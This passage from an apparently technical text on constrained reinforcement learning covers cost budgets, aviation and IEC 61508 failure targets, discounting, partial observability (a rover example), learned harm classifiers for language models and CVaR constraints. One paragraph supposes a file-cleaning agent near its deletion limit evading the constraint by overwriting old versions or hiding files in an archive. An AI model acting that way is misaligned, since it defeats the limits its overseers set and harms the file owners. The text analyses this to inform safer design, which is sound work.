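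Aviation keeps its limits apart. The FAA sets a maximum frequency for each class of failure, and a good record on minor failures earns no allowance for catastrophic ones:

| Severity of a failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | $10^{-3}$ or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ or less |
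| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | $10^{-9}$ or less |

Ray and colleagues instead folded all hazards into one constraint in their experiments. This is convenient for comparing algorithms, but it would be a poor choice for a real robot, because bumping into a moving object then counts the same as pressing the wrong button. A drawback of separate budgets is that they add up, so ten hazards with a budget of 0.001 each allow 0.01 violations per run in total.

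### The horizon, and what discounting does to late harm

A budget per run depends on what counts as a run. If the company splits each cleaning job into ten smaller jobs and keeps the budget at 0.001 per run, it permits ten times as much harm, even though no number in the specification has changed. A budget per hour or per thousand files avoids this. The period over which harm is counted also has to be long enough for the harm to appear. An employee may ask for a file two weeks after the run that deleted it, and the request has to be attributed to that run in the log.

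Discounting causes a subtler problem. Suppose an agent has a probability of 0.0001 of causing a violation at every step, and the designer uses the common discount factor of 0.99. In a run that never ends, the expected discounted cost is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.0001 = \frac{0.0001}{1-0.99} = 0.01 .$$

A designer who wants at most one violation per 10,000 steps should therefore set $d$ to 0.01. At that rate, an agent causes $1{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0.1$ violations on average in a run of 1,000 steps, or one violation per ten runs, while its discounted cost is still about 0.01. For long runs, a budget of 0.01 therefore does not mean one violation per 100 runs.

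The constraint also gives little weight to late harm. A violation at step 500 counts for $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.66%, of a violation at step 0. A policy that destroys one important file in every run therefore meets the budget of 0.01 if it does so at step 459 or later, because the violation then adds less than 0.01 to the expected discounted cost. If the reward has the same discount factor, the agent also has little to gain from what it does at step 500, but the constraint gives it almost no reason to be careful there.

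Wachi and colleagues give the cost a discount factor of its own, $\gamma_c$, which can be closer to 1 than the one for the reward. For the same agent and runs of 1,000 steps, the choice matters a lot:

| $\gamma_c$ | Weight of a violation at step 500 | Expected discounted cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 61% | 0.063 |
| 0.9999 | 95% | 0.095 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 100% | 0.100 |

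Many designers still use one discount factor for both reward and cost because, as Wachi and colleagues point out, reward and weighted cost then combine into a single sum that an ordinary algorithm can maximize. Lagrangian methods rely on this. The discounted cost is also the right quantity when runs have a constant chance of ending after each step. If that chance is 1%, runs last 100 steps on average and the probability that a run is still going at step $t$ is $0.99^t$, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted sum equals the expected number of violations. For runs of a fixed length, an undiscounted sum, which Ray and colleagues used, is easier to interpret and harder to misuse.

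### Where the budget comes from

Engineers have set limits on the frequency of dangerous failures for decades, and most of these limits translate directly into a budget. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a refinery in an emergency, grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Intertek (2026) reproduces the targets for each level. For a safety function that runs continuously or is needed often, the limit is a rate: fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1, and ten times fewer at each further level, down to $10^{-8}$ at SIL 4. For a function that may sit idle for years, the limit is the average probability that it fails when needed, which must be below 0.1 at SIL 1 and below 0.0001 at SIL 4.

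The designer turns an hourly rate into a budget per run by multiplying it by the length of the run. A robot that has to meet the SIL 2 limit of $10^{-6}$ per hour in six-minute runs gets a budget of $10^{-7}$ violations per run. A limit per demand is multiplied by the expected number of demands per run. If an agent may ignore one stop command in 1,000 and receives one in one run out of 50, its budget is $0.001 \times 0.02 = 0.00002$ ignored commands per run.

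The aviation limits show how to derive such a number. The FAA traces them to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British regulator estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in the airplane's systems caused 10% of them. It concluded that system faults in a new design should cause a severe accident no more than once in ten million hours. Checking this total would have meant analyzing every hazard on the airplane together, so the regulator assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of $10^{-9}$ per hour.

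*AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European version of the guidance, describes the number 100 as assumed "arbitrarily". The FAA defends the limits on the grounds that the safety airplanes achieve in service remains acceptable. The designer of an AI agent can copy the arithmetic by starting from a tolerable total, taking the agent's share, and dividing it among the hazards, but can't rely on decades of flying to justify the resulting limits.

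Road vehicles have a newer target. In a footnote to its rules for automated driving systems, the European Union suggests an indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, based on current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Because the unit is deaths, not crashes, a crash that kills three people has a cost of 3. Manufacturers may use other metrics if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to this freedom in the draft rules and argued that authorities should set acceptable safety levels. The objection is reasonable, because a manufacturer profits from a looser limit while other road users bear much of the risk.

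### One budget, many copies

A company that operates an agent at scale will see violations at very close to the average rate, although a budget on the average guarantees nothing about a single run. At 10,000 runs a day, a budget of 0.001 violations per run allows 10 expected violations a day, or 3,650 a year. If the company can tolerate at most one lost file a month, or one in 300,000 runs, the budget must be about 0.0000033 per run, which is 300 times stricter than the 0.001 that looked cautious for a single run.

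At the indicative European limit for road deaths, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive for ten hours a day would likewise cause 0.01 deaths a day, or between three and four a year. The FAA uses this kind of reasoning to define its strictest class, "extremely improbable", as failures that nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all airplanes of one type. If those airplanes fly 100 million hours in total, a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour gives an expected 0.1 failures.

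The expected number of violations doesn't depend on whether the copies fail independently, but how the violations are spread across days does. If each run has an independent chance of a violation, the company sees about 10 on most days and rarely more than 20. Now suppose that the agent commits no violations except on the one day in 1,000 when a software update changes the format of file dates, and that it deletes a needed file in each of that day's 10,000 runs. The average is still 10 a day, so the agent still meets the budget. Copies of one learned policy share all their weaknesses, so violations are likely to come in clusters. The FAA asks for a separate analysis of common causes because a calculation that assumes independent failures can be badly wrong.

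### How a learned policy differs from a part that fails

The targets in these standards were written for parts such as valves and relays, which fail at random at rates that engineers can measure on many identical units. A learned policy, by contrast, fails in situations it handles badly, so its failure rate depends on how often those situations arise. The same file-cleaning agent may cause 0.001 violations per run in the sales department and 0.1 in the legal department. A budget for a learned policy therefore means little without a description of where and how the agent will operate.

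Both standards treat design errors separately from random failures. The FAA intends its probabilities only for "statistically controllable" hazards. For complex systems, where nobody can test every state, it accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for writing, reviewing and checking requirements and designs. The process must be more rigorous when the possible effects are more serious. For software, IEC (2010) similarly requires developers to specify a "systematic capability", a grade for how well the development guards against design errors, and to follow set activities throughout the software's life. A learned policy resembles software in this respect, but no one wrote its rules, so a reviewer has much less to check.

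The aviation numbers also exclude errors by human decision-makers. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to the errors of pilots or maintenance staff, and relies instead on clear warnings and a manageable workload. An agent that drives a car or runs a file system makes decisions as a pilot does, so giving it a budget in violations per hour goes beyond what the FAA attempts.

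The FAA also requires more than a low enough rate. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and a calculated rate of $10^{-9}$ doesn't help if experience shows that the failure can happen. An agent that can permanently delete files without a second check would fail the single-failure rule whatever its expected cost. Rates this low are also very hard to confirm by testing.

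The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition of IEC 61508. The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence, which it treats as a class of software technology. But its AI requirements cover only the hazard and risk analysis and refer to outside guidance for the rest, so it is unlikely to specify the failure rate a designer should demand of a learned policy.

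### Costs for language models and their agents

Whether text is harmful is a matter of judgment, so researchers have often learned the cost of harmful text from people's labels. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and colleagues, is an early example. Wachi and colleagues cite it as a representative way to keep a language model helpful while preventing harmful output. Annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the method then trains one model to predict the reward and another to predict the cost.

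Labels can also apply to a whole run. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) trained a neural network on stretches of recorded behavior labeled safe or unsafe. Their method suits any agent whose mistakes are visible only in sequence, though they tested it on simulated control tasks, not text. At each step, the network gives the probability that the behavior is still safe given what came before, and the product of these probabilities is the run's score. A run of 200 steps with 0.999 at each step scores 0.82, and a single very low probability makes the whole score low. The constraint requires the average score to stay above a threshold, which limits the share of unsafe runs without anyone having to choose a numerical cost for each bad step. In the experiments, the labels came from a fixed rule hidden from the agent, so they were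 more consistent than human labels would be.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* also learns the thresholds. The method fits several flat boundaries that separate safe examples from unsafe ones, based on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Each boundary acts as one constraint, and together they enclose a safe region. While the model is writing, an algorithm checks whether its activations are inside the region and, if they aren't, tries to move them back with as small a change as possible. This works on a finished model without retraining. However, because the thresholds come from the fitting, nobody has decided how much harm is acceptable, and a regulator would have no budget to inspect.

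The boundaries reached a test accuracy of about 91% with two of the language models and 84% with the smallest. Errors of this size are manageable in a filter, but they would ruin a strict budget. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 10% of harmful runs and 10% of harmless ones, and the agent really causes harm in one run in 1,000. The classifier then flags

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999 \approx 0.101$$

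of all runs, and more than 99% of the flagged runs are harmless. If the real harm rises tenfold, the measured cost only goes up to 0.108. An agent that never did any harm would still measure 0.1, far above a budget of 0.001. Training makes this worse, because it steers the agent away from whatever the classifier flags, including harmless behavior, and does nothing to steer it away from harm that the classifier misses.

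Costs are much easier to define when they are prices. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pay for each use of an outside tool, such as a financial database, and have a fixed amount of money for each task. The agent knows every price in advance, and an answer that goes over budget earns nothing. Liu and colleagues found that strong models often overspent even with budget updates after every call, mainly because they kept retrying failed calls. More advanced reasoning models stayed within budget more often but became too cautious and solved fewer tasks than the budget allowed.

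INTENT checks each call before the agent makes it. It simulates the rest of the agent's plan and divides the price of each planned call by the probability $\rho$ that the call will return what the agent needs, since an agent that retries until it succeeds needs $1/\rho$ attempts on average. A call that costs 2 and succeeds 40% of the time counts as 5, and one that costs 3 and succeeds 75% of the time counts as 4. A plan with both calls has an estimated cost of 9, so INTENT rejects it if the agent has only 8 left. A designer who is willing to take more risk can scale the estimate down. INTENT also blocks any call that costs more than the agent has left, so the limit holds in every task and not just on average.

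Liu and colleagues argue against training an agent to respect such a budget, because tools and prices change too often and practicing with paid tools is expensive. That argument is convincing for prices but applies less well to harm, since deleting the wrong file is just as bad next month as it is today. Prices also don't measure harm; a command that deletes a customer database may be free.

### Whether a constraint only moves the problem

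Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that it doesn't solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an agent behave as its users intend. They argue that constraints just move the problem from the reward to the cost, since designers can get a cost function wrong too. Low and Kumar, who themselves work on constraints, see no reason why designing a cost should be easier than designing a reward.

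In the easier version of one Safety Gym navigation task, there is a fragile vase among the danger areas, but the designers deliberately assigned no cost to hitting it. An agent trained there has no incentive to avoid the vase, and it would behave the same way if the designers had left out the cost by mistake.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with the usual approach to alignment, learning what people want from human data, because the same techniques can learn a cost function. They also conjecture that dividing an agent's instructions into "do"s and "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and makes agents meet them more reliably. They reason that algorithms that exploit a problem's structure usually need less data, but they offer no experiment that tests the conjecture.

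The critics are right that a budget is only as good as the cost function behind it. But a constraint does protect against setting the reward too high. As with the rover's two tunnels, that mistake can make an agent with a fixed penalty accept more harm, but it doesn't change a budget. A cost function is also simpler than a reward function, because it has to recognize bad events but doesn't have to rank everything an agent might do. Low and Kumar's argument for using labels supports this, since they note that people find it easier to spot an unsafe pattern in a recorded run than to demonstrate what an expert would do.

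Moving a safety requirement from the reward to a cost is real progress for harms that people can list and recognize, but the constraint gives no protection against harms that nobody has listed. It may increase the danger from those harms, because it makes the unlisted routes to reward relatively more attractive. For example, a file-cleaning agent that is close to its deletion limit can still free up space by overwriting old versions or by moving files to an archive where nobody will find them.

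## What hidden state does to a cost constraint

Cost depends on the true state, which the agent can't see. The agent has to plan with estimates, so whether it stays within a budget depends on how good those estimates are and how much it can find out before it acts. The rover's choice between two tunnels illustrates this with numbers. As before, entering tunnel A earns 4 more points than entering tunnel B.

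### Costs known only as estimates

With belief $b$, the expected cost of action $a$ is

$$C(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a).$$

For tunnel A, the expected cost is 10 times the believed probability of rocks. In *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, Lee, Jang and colleagues use these expected costs to turn a constrained POMDP into a constrained MDP whose states are beliefs. The conversion loses nothing as long as the beliefs are right. For a rover that always enters A, the estimates of 8 and 2 average to its true expected cost of 5.

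The cost an agent has already incurred can be just as uncertain. Suppose the rover crosses A after one "clear" reading, cannot inspect its wheels, and still has another tunnel ahead. It estimates its cost so far as 2, which seems to leave 3 of its budget of 5. But in one out of five such runs, the true cost is already 10.

Ho and colleagues track this running total as

$$W(h_t) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \gamma^\tau\, C(b_\tau, a_\tau),$$

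where $b_\tau$ is the belief the agent held when it acted. Later evidence doesn't revise the sum. If the rover did have a wheel sensor that is right 80% of the time, and it reported damage, the probability that A was rocky would rise from 0.2 to $0.16/0.32 = 0.5$. The best estimate of the cost incurred would then be 5, but $W$ would stay at 2.

Agents that learn from camera images usually have no exact belief to use in these formulas. Hogewind and colleagues train a neural network to infer a compact description of the hidden state from past images and actions, and to predict from it whether the next step will have a cost. This prediction replaces $C(b,a)$, but its accuracy depends on the training.

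### Why a strict ban can close the tunnel

Suppose the designer replaces the budget with a ban on crossing rocks. After $n$ "clear" readings in a row, with independent errors, the belief that A is rocky is

$$\frac{0.2^n}{0.2^n + 0.8^n} = \frac{1}{1+4^n}.$$

The probability that tunnel A is rocky is 20% after one clear reading, 5.9% after two, 0.1% after five and about one in a million after ten. It never reaches zero, so a worst-case constraint permanently rules out tunnel A, even though A is clear in half of all runs. The rover can still use tunnel B, but if B might also be rocky, the rover could satisfy the constraint only by staying where it is. For this reason, Ho and colleagues consider worst-case constraints potentially too conservative for POMDPs.

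The kind of error a sensor makes matters more for a ban than its overall accuracy. A sensor that never misses rocks but reads "rocky" in 40% of clear tunnels is also right 80% of the time overall. Its "clear" readings are always correct, so the rover can enter A in 30% of runs without ever touching a rock.

A ban is also workable if errors have a known maximum size. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) represents the agent's knowledge as a set of possible next states, without probabilities, and permits an action only if every state in the set is safe. A robot whose distance sensor is never off by more than 10 centimeters can obey a ban on collisions by keeping a slightly larger margin, but no margin is enough if the errors have no maximum size, even if large ones are rare.

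### What another reading is worth

An agent can lower its expected cost by finding out more before it acts. Entering A after a single "clear" reading has an expected cost of 1. If the rover requires two independent "clear" readings, it hits rocks only when the tunnel is rocky and the sensor is wrong twice, so the expected cost falls to

$$0.5 \times 0.2^2 \times 10 = 0.2.$$

The rover also turns away from clear tunnels more often, because both readings are correct in only 64% of them. It can avoid most of this loss by taking readings in pairs. If both are "clear", it enters A, and if both are "rocky", it takes B. If they disagree, the belief returns to 0.5 and the rover takes another pair. It needs 2.9 readings on average.

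| Rule for entering A | Runs in which the rover enters | Expected cost | Expected extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 5 | 4 |
| After one "clear" reading | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| After two "clear" readings out of two | 34% | 0.2 | 1.36 |
| Pairs of readings until both agree | 50% | 0.29 | 2 |

Better sensing helps most when the budget is tight, at least for the first extra reading. With a budget of 0.2, a rover with one reading may enter A after only one in five "clear" readings, which earns 0.4 extra points. A second reading raises this to 1.36. With a budget of 1, the second reading adds nothing. The best policy with two readings enters after two "clear" readings and after half of the mixed pairs, and it earns 2 extra points, the same as with one reading.

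The rover also needs memory to benefit from a second reading. If it takes two readings but acts only on the latest, it enters after "clear, clear" and also after "rocky, clear". The second sequence occurs in 16% of runs and leaves a belief of 0.5. Those runs add $0.16 \times 5 = 0.8$ to the expected cost, which brings it back to 1. To meet a budget of 0.2, the rover has to remember the first reading or the resulting belief.

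### When the belief is wrong

All these calculations assume the sensor is right 80% of the time. If dust has reduced this to 60% and the rover still uses 80% in its calculations, the sensor reads "clear" in 40% of rocky tunnels and the true costs are higher than the rover computes.

| "Clear" readings required | Cost the rover computes | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
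| 3 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

With a budget of 1, the one-reading rule has a true cost of 2, but the rover calculates a cost of exactly 1. Each extra reading lowers the true cost but increases the factor by which the rover underestimates it, because the rover multiplies in the same error each time.

The rover's operators can detect the fault from how often two readings of the same tunnel agree, which is 68% of the time for the good sensor and 52% for the dusty one. They can't detect it by counting "clear" readings, since half of all readings are "clear" at either accuracy. Comparing readings requires no knowledge of the rocks, but the errors must be independent. If a scratch on the lens makes the second reading always repeat the first, the readings agree every time and the sensor looks perfect. Requiring two "clear" readings then has an expected cost of 1, not 0.2.

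The rover can also underestimate cost when its accuracy figure is correct only on average. Suppose the sensor is right 95% of the time in well-lit caves and 65% in dark ones, and the rover visits both equally often. The average is 80%, and the one-reading rule has an expected cost of 1, as the rover computes. But the two-reading rule has an expected cost of about 0.31, over 50% more than the rover computes. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) models how noise varies with state in vision-based sensors. In simulations, its controller was less cautious and followed its path more accurately than one that assumed the same noise everywhere.

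Experiments with robots confirm that average accuracy is a poor guide. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a safety filter that predicts outcomes in a simulated copy of the scene. When object positions in the copy were off by a median of 2.35 millimeters, the filter still detected unsafe plans well, but its score for choosing a safe alternative fell from 1.00 to 0.61 (random choice would score 0.28). On another set of tasks, it tolerated much larger errors. A realistic position estimator also reduced performance more than random noise with a similar median error of about half a millimeter, because the estimator's errors were larger on the objects in the task.

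Errors can also make an agent too cautious. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a planner with noisy distance measurements stopped short of its goal because it saw danger where there was none. A planner with exact distances but a badly wrong model of its own speed planned a safe path and then violated the constraints with three of five random seeds. Sensor errors can be dangerous too, since the dusty sensor makes the rover take more risk than it estimates. Whether an error makes the agent overestimate or underestimate risk matters more than whether it comes from the sensor or the motion model.

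An agent that minimizes estimated cost tends to choose options whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose five routes each have a true expected cost of 2, and the agent independently estimates each as either 1 or 3 with equal probability. If it picks the route with the lowest estimate, it will expect half the true cost in 31 cases out of 32, because at least one estimate will be 1. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an extra cost based on a memory of past experience, which brought the gap between estimated and true cost close to zero in its tests. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating the model's prediction errors from observations during operation and making the safety estimate more cautious accordingly.

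### Unknown rules as hidden state

If the operators are unsure of the sensor's accuracy, they can make it part of the hidden state. Suppose it is equally likely to be 80% or 60%. The one-reading rule then has an expected cost of 1.5, halfway between 1 and 2. The rover can learn which accuracy is correct from how often its readings agree.

Lee and colleagues apply this idea to an agent that sees the state but doesn't know the transition probabilities $\theta$. They treat the pair $(s,\theta)$ as the state of a constrained POMDP. The agent's belief about $\theta$ is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a table of counts. Each time action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, the agent adds 1 to the entry for $(s,a,s')$. If it starts with one count each for "slips" and "doesn't slip" and then slips twice in ten moves, the counts become 3 and 9, and it estimates the probability of slipping at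 25%. The agent accounts for future updates to these counts when it plans, so a single budget covers both the cost of doing the task and the cost of learning $\theta$.

One test problem is a chain of five states. One action leads toward a large reward at the far end but has a cost of 1 each time, while the other brings a small reward at no cost. Either action may slip and have the other's effect. The agent has to learn a single slip probability in one version and a separate one for each action in the other.

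| Budget | Reward, one unknown | Cost, one unknown | Reward, two unknowns | Cost, two unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 340 | 91 | 327 | 84 |
| 75 | 315 | 71 | 307 | 66 |
| 50 | 290 | 48 | 276 | 44 |
| 25 | 235 | 24 | 227 | 22 |

When the agent had more to learn, it left more of the budget unused and earned less reward. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the caution it needs to meet the constraint under greater uncertainty. The differences in reward are about as large as the margins of error, but the agent with more to learn earned less at every budget, and also in a second task, where it has to avoid a cliff.

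The method still has to approximate the belief, which can leave much of the budget unused. In a task where a cart balances a pole and the cost is the cart's distance from the center, the method predicted a cost of exactly 30 under a budget of 30, but the real cost was 7. The agent stayed so close to the center that it let the pole fall much more often than with a budget of 50. On the cliff task, an older method exceeded its budget of 30, with a cost of 55.

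A budget of this kind holds on average over all the environments that the agent considers possible. The rover's one-reading rule meets a budget of 1.5 on average, but its expected cost is 2 in a cave where the sensor is only 60% accurate. A designer could instead require the budget to hold in every possible environment. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2026) studies this worst-case approach for rewards. Applied to the rover's cost, it would allow entry on only three in four "clear" readings and reduce the extra reward from 2 to 1.5.

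Both approaches need some prior knowledge. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* points out that an agent with no model can only learn which actions are unsafe by trying them, so it will inevitably violate its constraints.

### Costs that nobody observes

So far, the rover has been able to plan without observing its costs because it knows how likely rocks are and what they cost. An agent that has to learn these facts has a much harder problem if it can't observe its costs.

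*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. The agent starts in a neutral state (reward 0.5) and then moves between a good state (reward 1) and a bad state (reward 0). It has two actions. In one possible world, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad one, and in the other world it is the reverse. The agent knows all this except which world it is in. Every state looks the same to it, so it cannot find out by experimenting, even though it can reverse any mistake.

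The example becomes a safety problem if we define the cost as 1 minus the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that knew which world it was in would have a total cost of 0.5, all from the starting state. An agent that considers both worlds equally likely has an expected cost of 0.5 at every step, or 50 in total, whatever it does. The first agent can therefore meet a budget of 10 in either world, but the second has no feasible policy.

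The usual estimate of expected reward can hide the problem. Learning is commonly measured by regret, the gap between what an agent earns and what it would have earned had it known the rules from the start. If the designer replaces the hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's observations, both the ignorant agent and the informed one appear to earn 0.5 per step, so the calculated regret is zero. The ignorant agent actually earns 50 in total, while the informed one earns 99.5.

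Kosoy's solution is to let rewards depend only on differences that the agent could in principle observe. She proves that for every such reward, some experiment gives an estimate of it that is right on average. The experiment may be impractical, though. In one of her examples, a machine shapes metal inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look ruins the work. Similarly, an agent that deletes files could ask each owner whether they still need a file, but this would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

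An agent may not seek information if getting it reduces its reward. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can see the value of the coins it collects only after pressing a button, and it loses reward while the button is on. An agent that explores by assuming the best about anything unknown assumes that a small coin nearby is as valuable as a large one, so it takes the small coin and never has a reason to press the button.

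*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) has an agent assume the worst about rewards it can never observe. In its example, the agent can choose gold bars, a snake, or a path that leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but it never sees the path's outcome. The agent tries the path often enough to be confident that it can't learn the outcome, and then avoids it. The equivalent for a cost constraint is to assign the maximum cost to any action whose harm the agent can never observe. That is a sensible default, but the agent may already do the harm while it is trying the action to see whether it can observe the result. The default also has the same drawback as a strict ban, because an agent that never learns whether anyone needed a deleted file will stop deleting files.

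### What is too hard to compute or learn

Even with a perfect model, finding a policy that meets a budget can be very hard. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about a budget of zero. The result is that deciding whether a POMDP has a policy with an expected total cost of 0 over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. Computer scientists generally believe that some of these problems take exponential time.

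Planning is harder when runs have no time limit. Madani et al. proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a good enough policy exists, including in problems where the agent must avoid certain states. Discounting helps somewhat because, as Latha and colleagues explain, an algorithm can ignore everything after step $N$ and be wrong by at most $\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$, if no single step costs more than 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 requires planning 917 steps ahead, which is possible in principle, but the number of histories of that length is enormous.

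Finding the best policy that uses only the current observation is still NP-hard, as Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) note in their summary of earlier work in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. Bovy and colleagues show that exact planning remains PSPACE-hard even if the agent has a 50% chance of seeing the true state at each step.

Approximate planning is easier when observations are informative. Dobson and colleagues assume that some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. With $\rho = 0.8$, at least one of three independent guesses is right at least 99.2% of the time. The agent doesn't know which one, but it can track when the last correct guess probably occurred, which takes far less computation than following every possible history. Planning time grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's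 size but much more slowly than an exponential.

The running time has $1/\rho$ in its exponent, so it is too long for the result to be useful when $\rho$ is small. If a web page looks the same for a million different states of the server, $\rho$ is at most one in a million. The result also covers only reward, which in this model depends on what the agent observes, so it doesn't directly apply to a limit on harm the agent doesn't observe.

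Learning by trial and error adds a separate problem. In the worst case, the number of runs an agent needs grows exponentially with the length of each run, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in 2016. The hard cases resemble a combination lock that gives no feedback until the end. With three actions and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. If every wrong one does harm, the agent will exceed any reasonable budget long before it finds the right one.

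*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent can learn from a manageable number of runs if its observations always carry some information that distinguishes the hidden states. But the paper's algorithm still needs an impractical amount of computation. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) proves that even in this easier class, the data an agent needs must grow with the product of the numbers of states, actions and observations. For an agent whose hidden state is a company's file system, that product is far too large unless the designer can simplify the problem.

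These results rule out a general method that takes any constrained POMDP and quickly returns the best feasible policy, or correctly reports that none exists. Particular problems may still have good solutions, and the rover's can be worked out by hand. Estimating the expected cost of one given policy, by running it many times in a simulator, is also much easier than searching through all policies. But if training fails to produce an agent that meets the budget, the designer usually can't tell whether no policy can meet it or the algorithm just didn't find one that does.

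## Choosing between an average, a tail and a ban

Under an expected-cost budget, a small harm in every run can count the same as a large harm in a few runs. Suppose a steady policy has a cost of 1 in every run, while a risky policy has a cost of 100 in 1% of runs and no cost in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, so any budget allows both policies or neither. If the cost measures minutes of staff time, a company may have no reason to prefer one to the other. But if a cost of 100 means the agent has destroyed a customer database, the company needs a constraint that separates them.

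### Other ways to limit cost

Let $X = \sum_{t=0}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)$ be the total cost of a run. A budget limits the average of $X$. The main alternatives limit its upper tail, its highest possible value or the cost of each step.

| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected-cost budget | $\mathbb{E}[X] \le d$ |
| Chance constraint | $P(X > m) \le \delta$ |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) \le k$ |
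| Almost-sure cumulative constraint | $P(X \le d) = 1$ |
| Expected per-step constraint | $\mathbb{E}[c(s_t,a_t)] \le \xi_t$ for every $t$ |
| Almost-sure per-step constraint | $P(c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi_t) = 1$ for every $t$ |

A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a level $m$. If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and $m$ is 0, it limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during a run.

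CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Rockafellar and Uryasev gave a convenient formula for it in 2000:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,X-\eta)\bigr]\right\}$$

For the risky policy and the worst 5% of runs, the minimum is at $\eta = 0$ and equals $1/0.05 = 20$. The worst five runs in a typical hundred cost 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which also average 20. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost.

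An almost-sure constraint is a ban on exceeding the limit. The per-step version suits rules such as a speed limit that changes along the road, an example from Wachi and colleagues. But per-step limits don't necessarily keep the total low. A limit of 10 per step forbids a single cost of 100 but allows a cost of 1 in each of 100 steps, for a total of 100.

The table adds an extreme policy, which costs 10,000 in one run out of 10,000 and nothing otherwise.

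| Measure | Steady | Risky | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost above 10 | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% of runs | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Highest possible cost | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

A limit of 0.5% on the probability of a cost above 10 admits the steady policy and rejects the risky one. But it also admits the extreme policy, because a chance constraint does not measure how far a run's cost exceeds the level. The choice of level also matters. If the designer instead allows a cost above 0.5 in at most 5% of runs, only the steady policy fails.

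CVaR takes the size of a loss into account, but it distinguishes the risky policy from the extreme one only when it averages over less than the worst 1% of runs. Over the worst 5%, both policies have a CVaR of 20, because the extreme policy's larger losses are correspondingly rarer.

A constraint on average cost is equivalent to a chance constraint if each run costs either zero or one fixed amount. The rover's cost is either 0 or 10, so a budget of 1 allows the same policies as a 10% limit on the probability of hitting rocks. The choice matters when losses differ in size or can happen more than once in a run.

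CVaR doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses the name for a limit on the average excess over a cap, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, X-m)] \le \beta$. With a cap of 10, the risky policy has an average excess of 0.9. Setting $\eta = m$ in the formula above shows that the worst-fraction average is at most $m + \beta/\alpha$, which is 28 for the worst 5% of runs when $m = 10$ and $\beta = 0.9$. The two quantities are related, but a designer can't substitute one for the other.

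### Which constraints imply which

Wachi and colleagues compare constraints by the policies they admit. They call one constraint transformable into another if some choice of limits in the other admits exactly the same policies. A constraint is a conservative approximation of another if every policy it admits also satisfies the other. They prove these relations:

- A budget on the expected number of unsafe steps is transformable into an expected-cost budget, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step.
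- An expected-cost budget is transformable into expected per-step limits.
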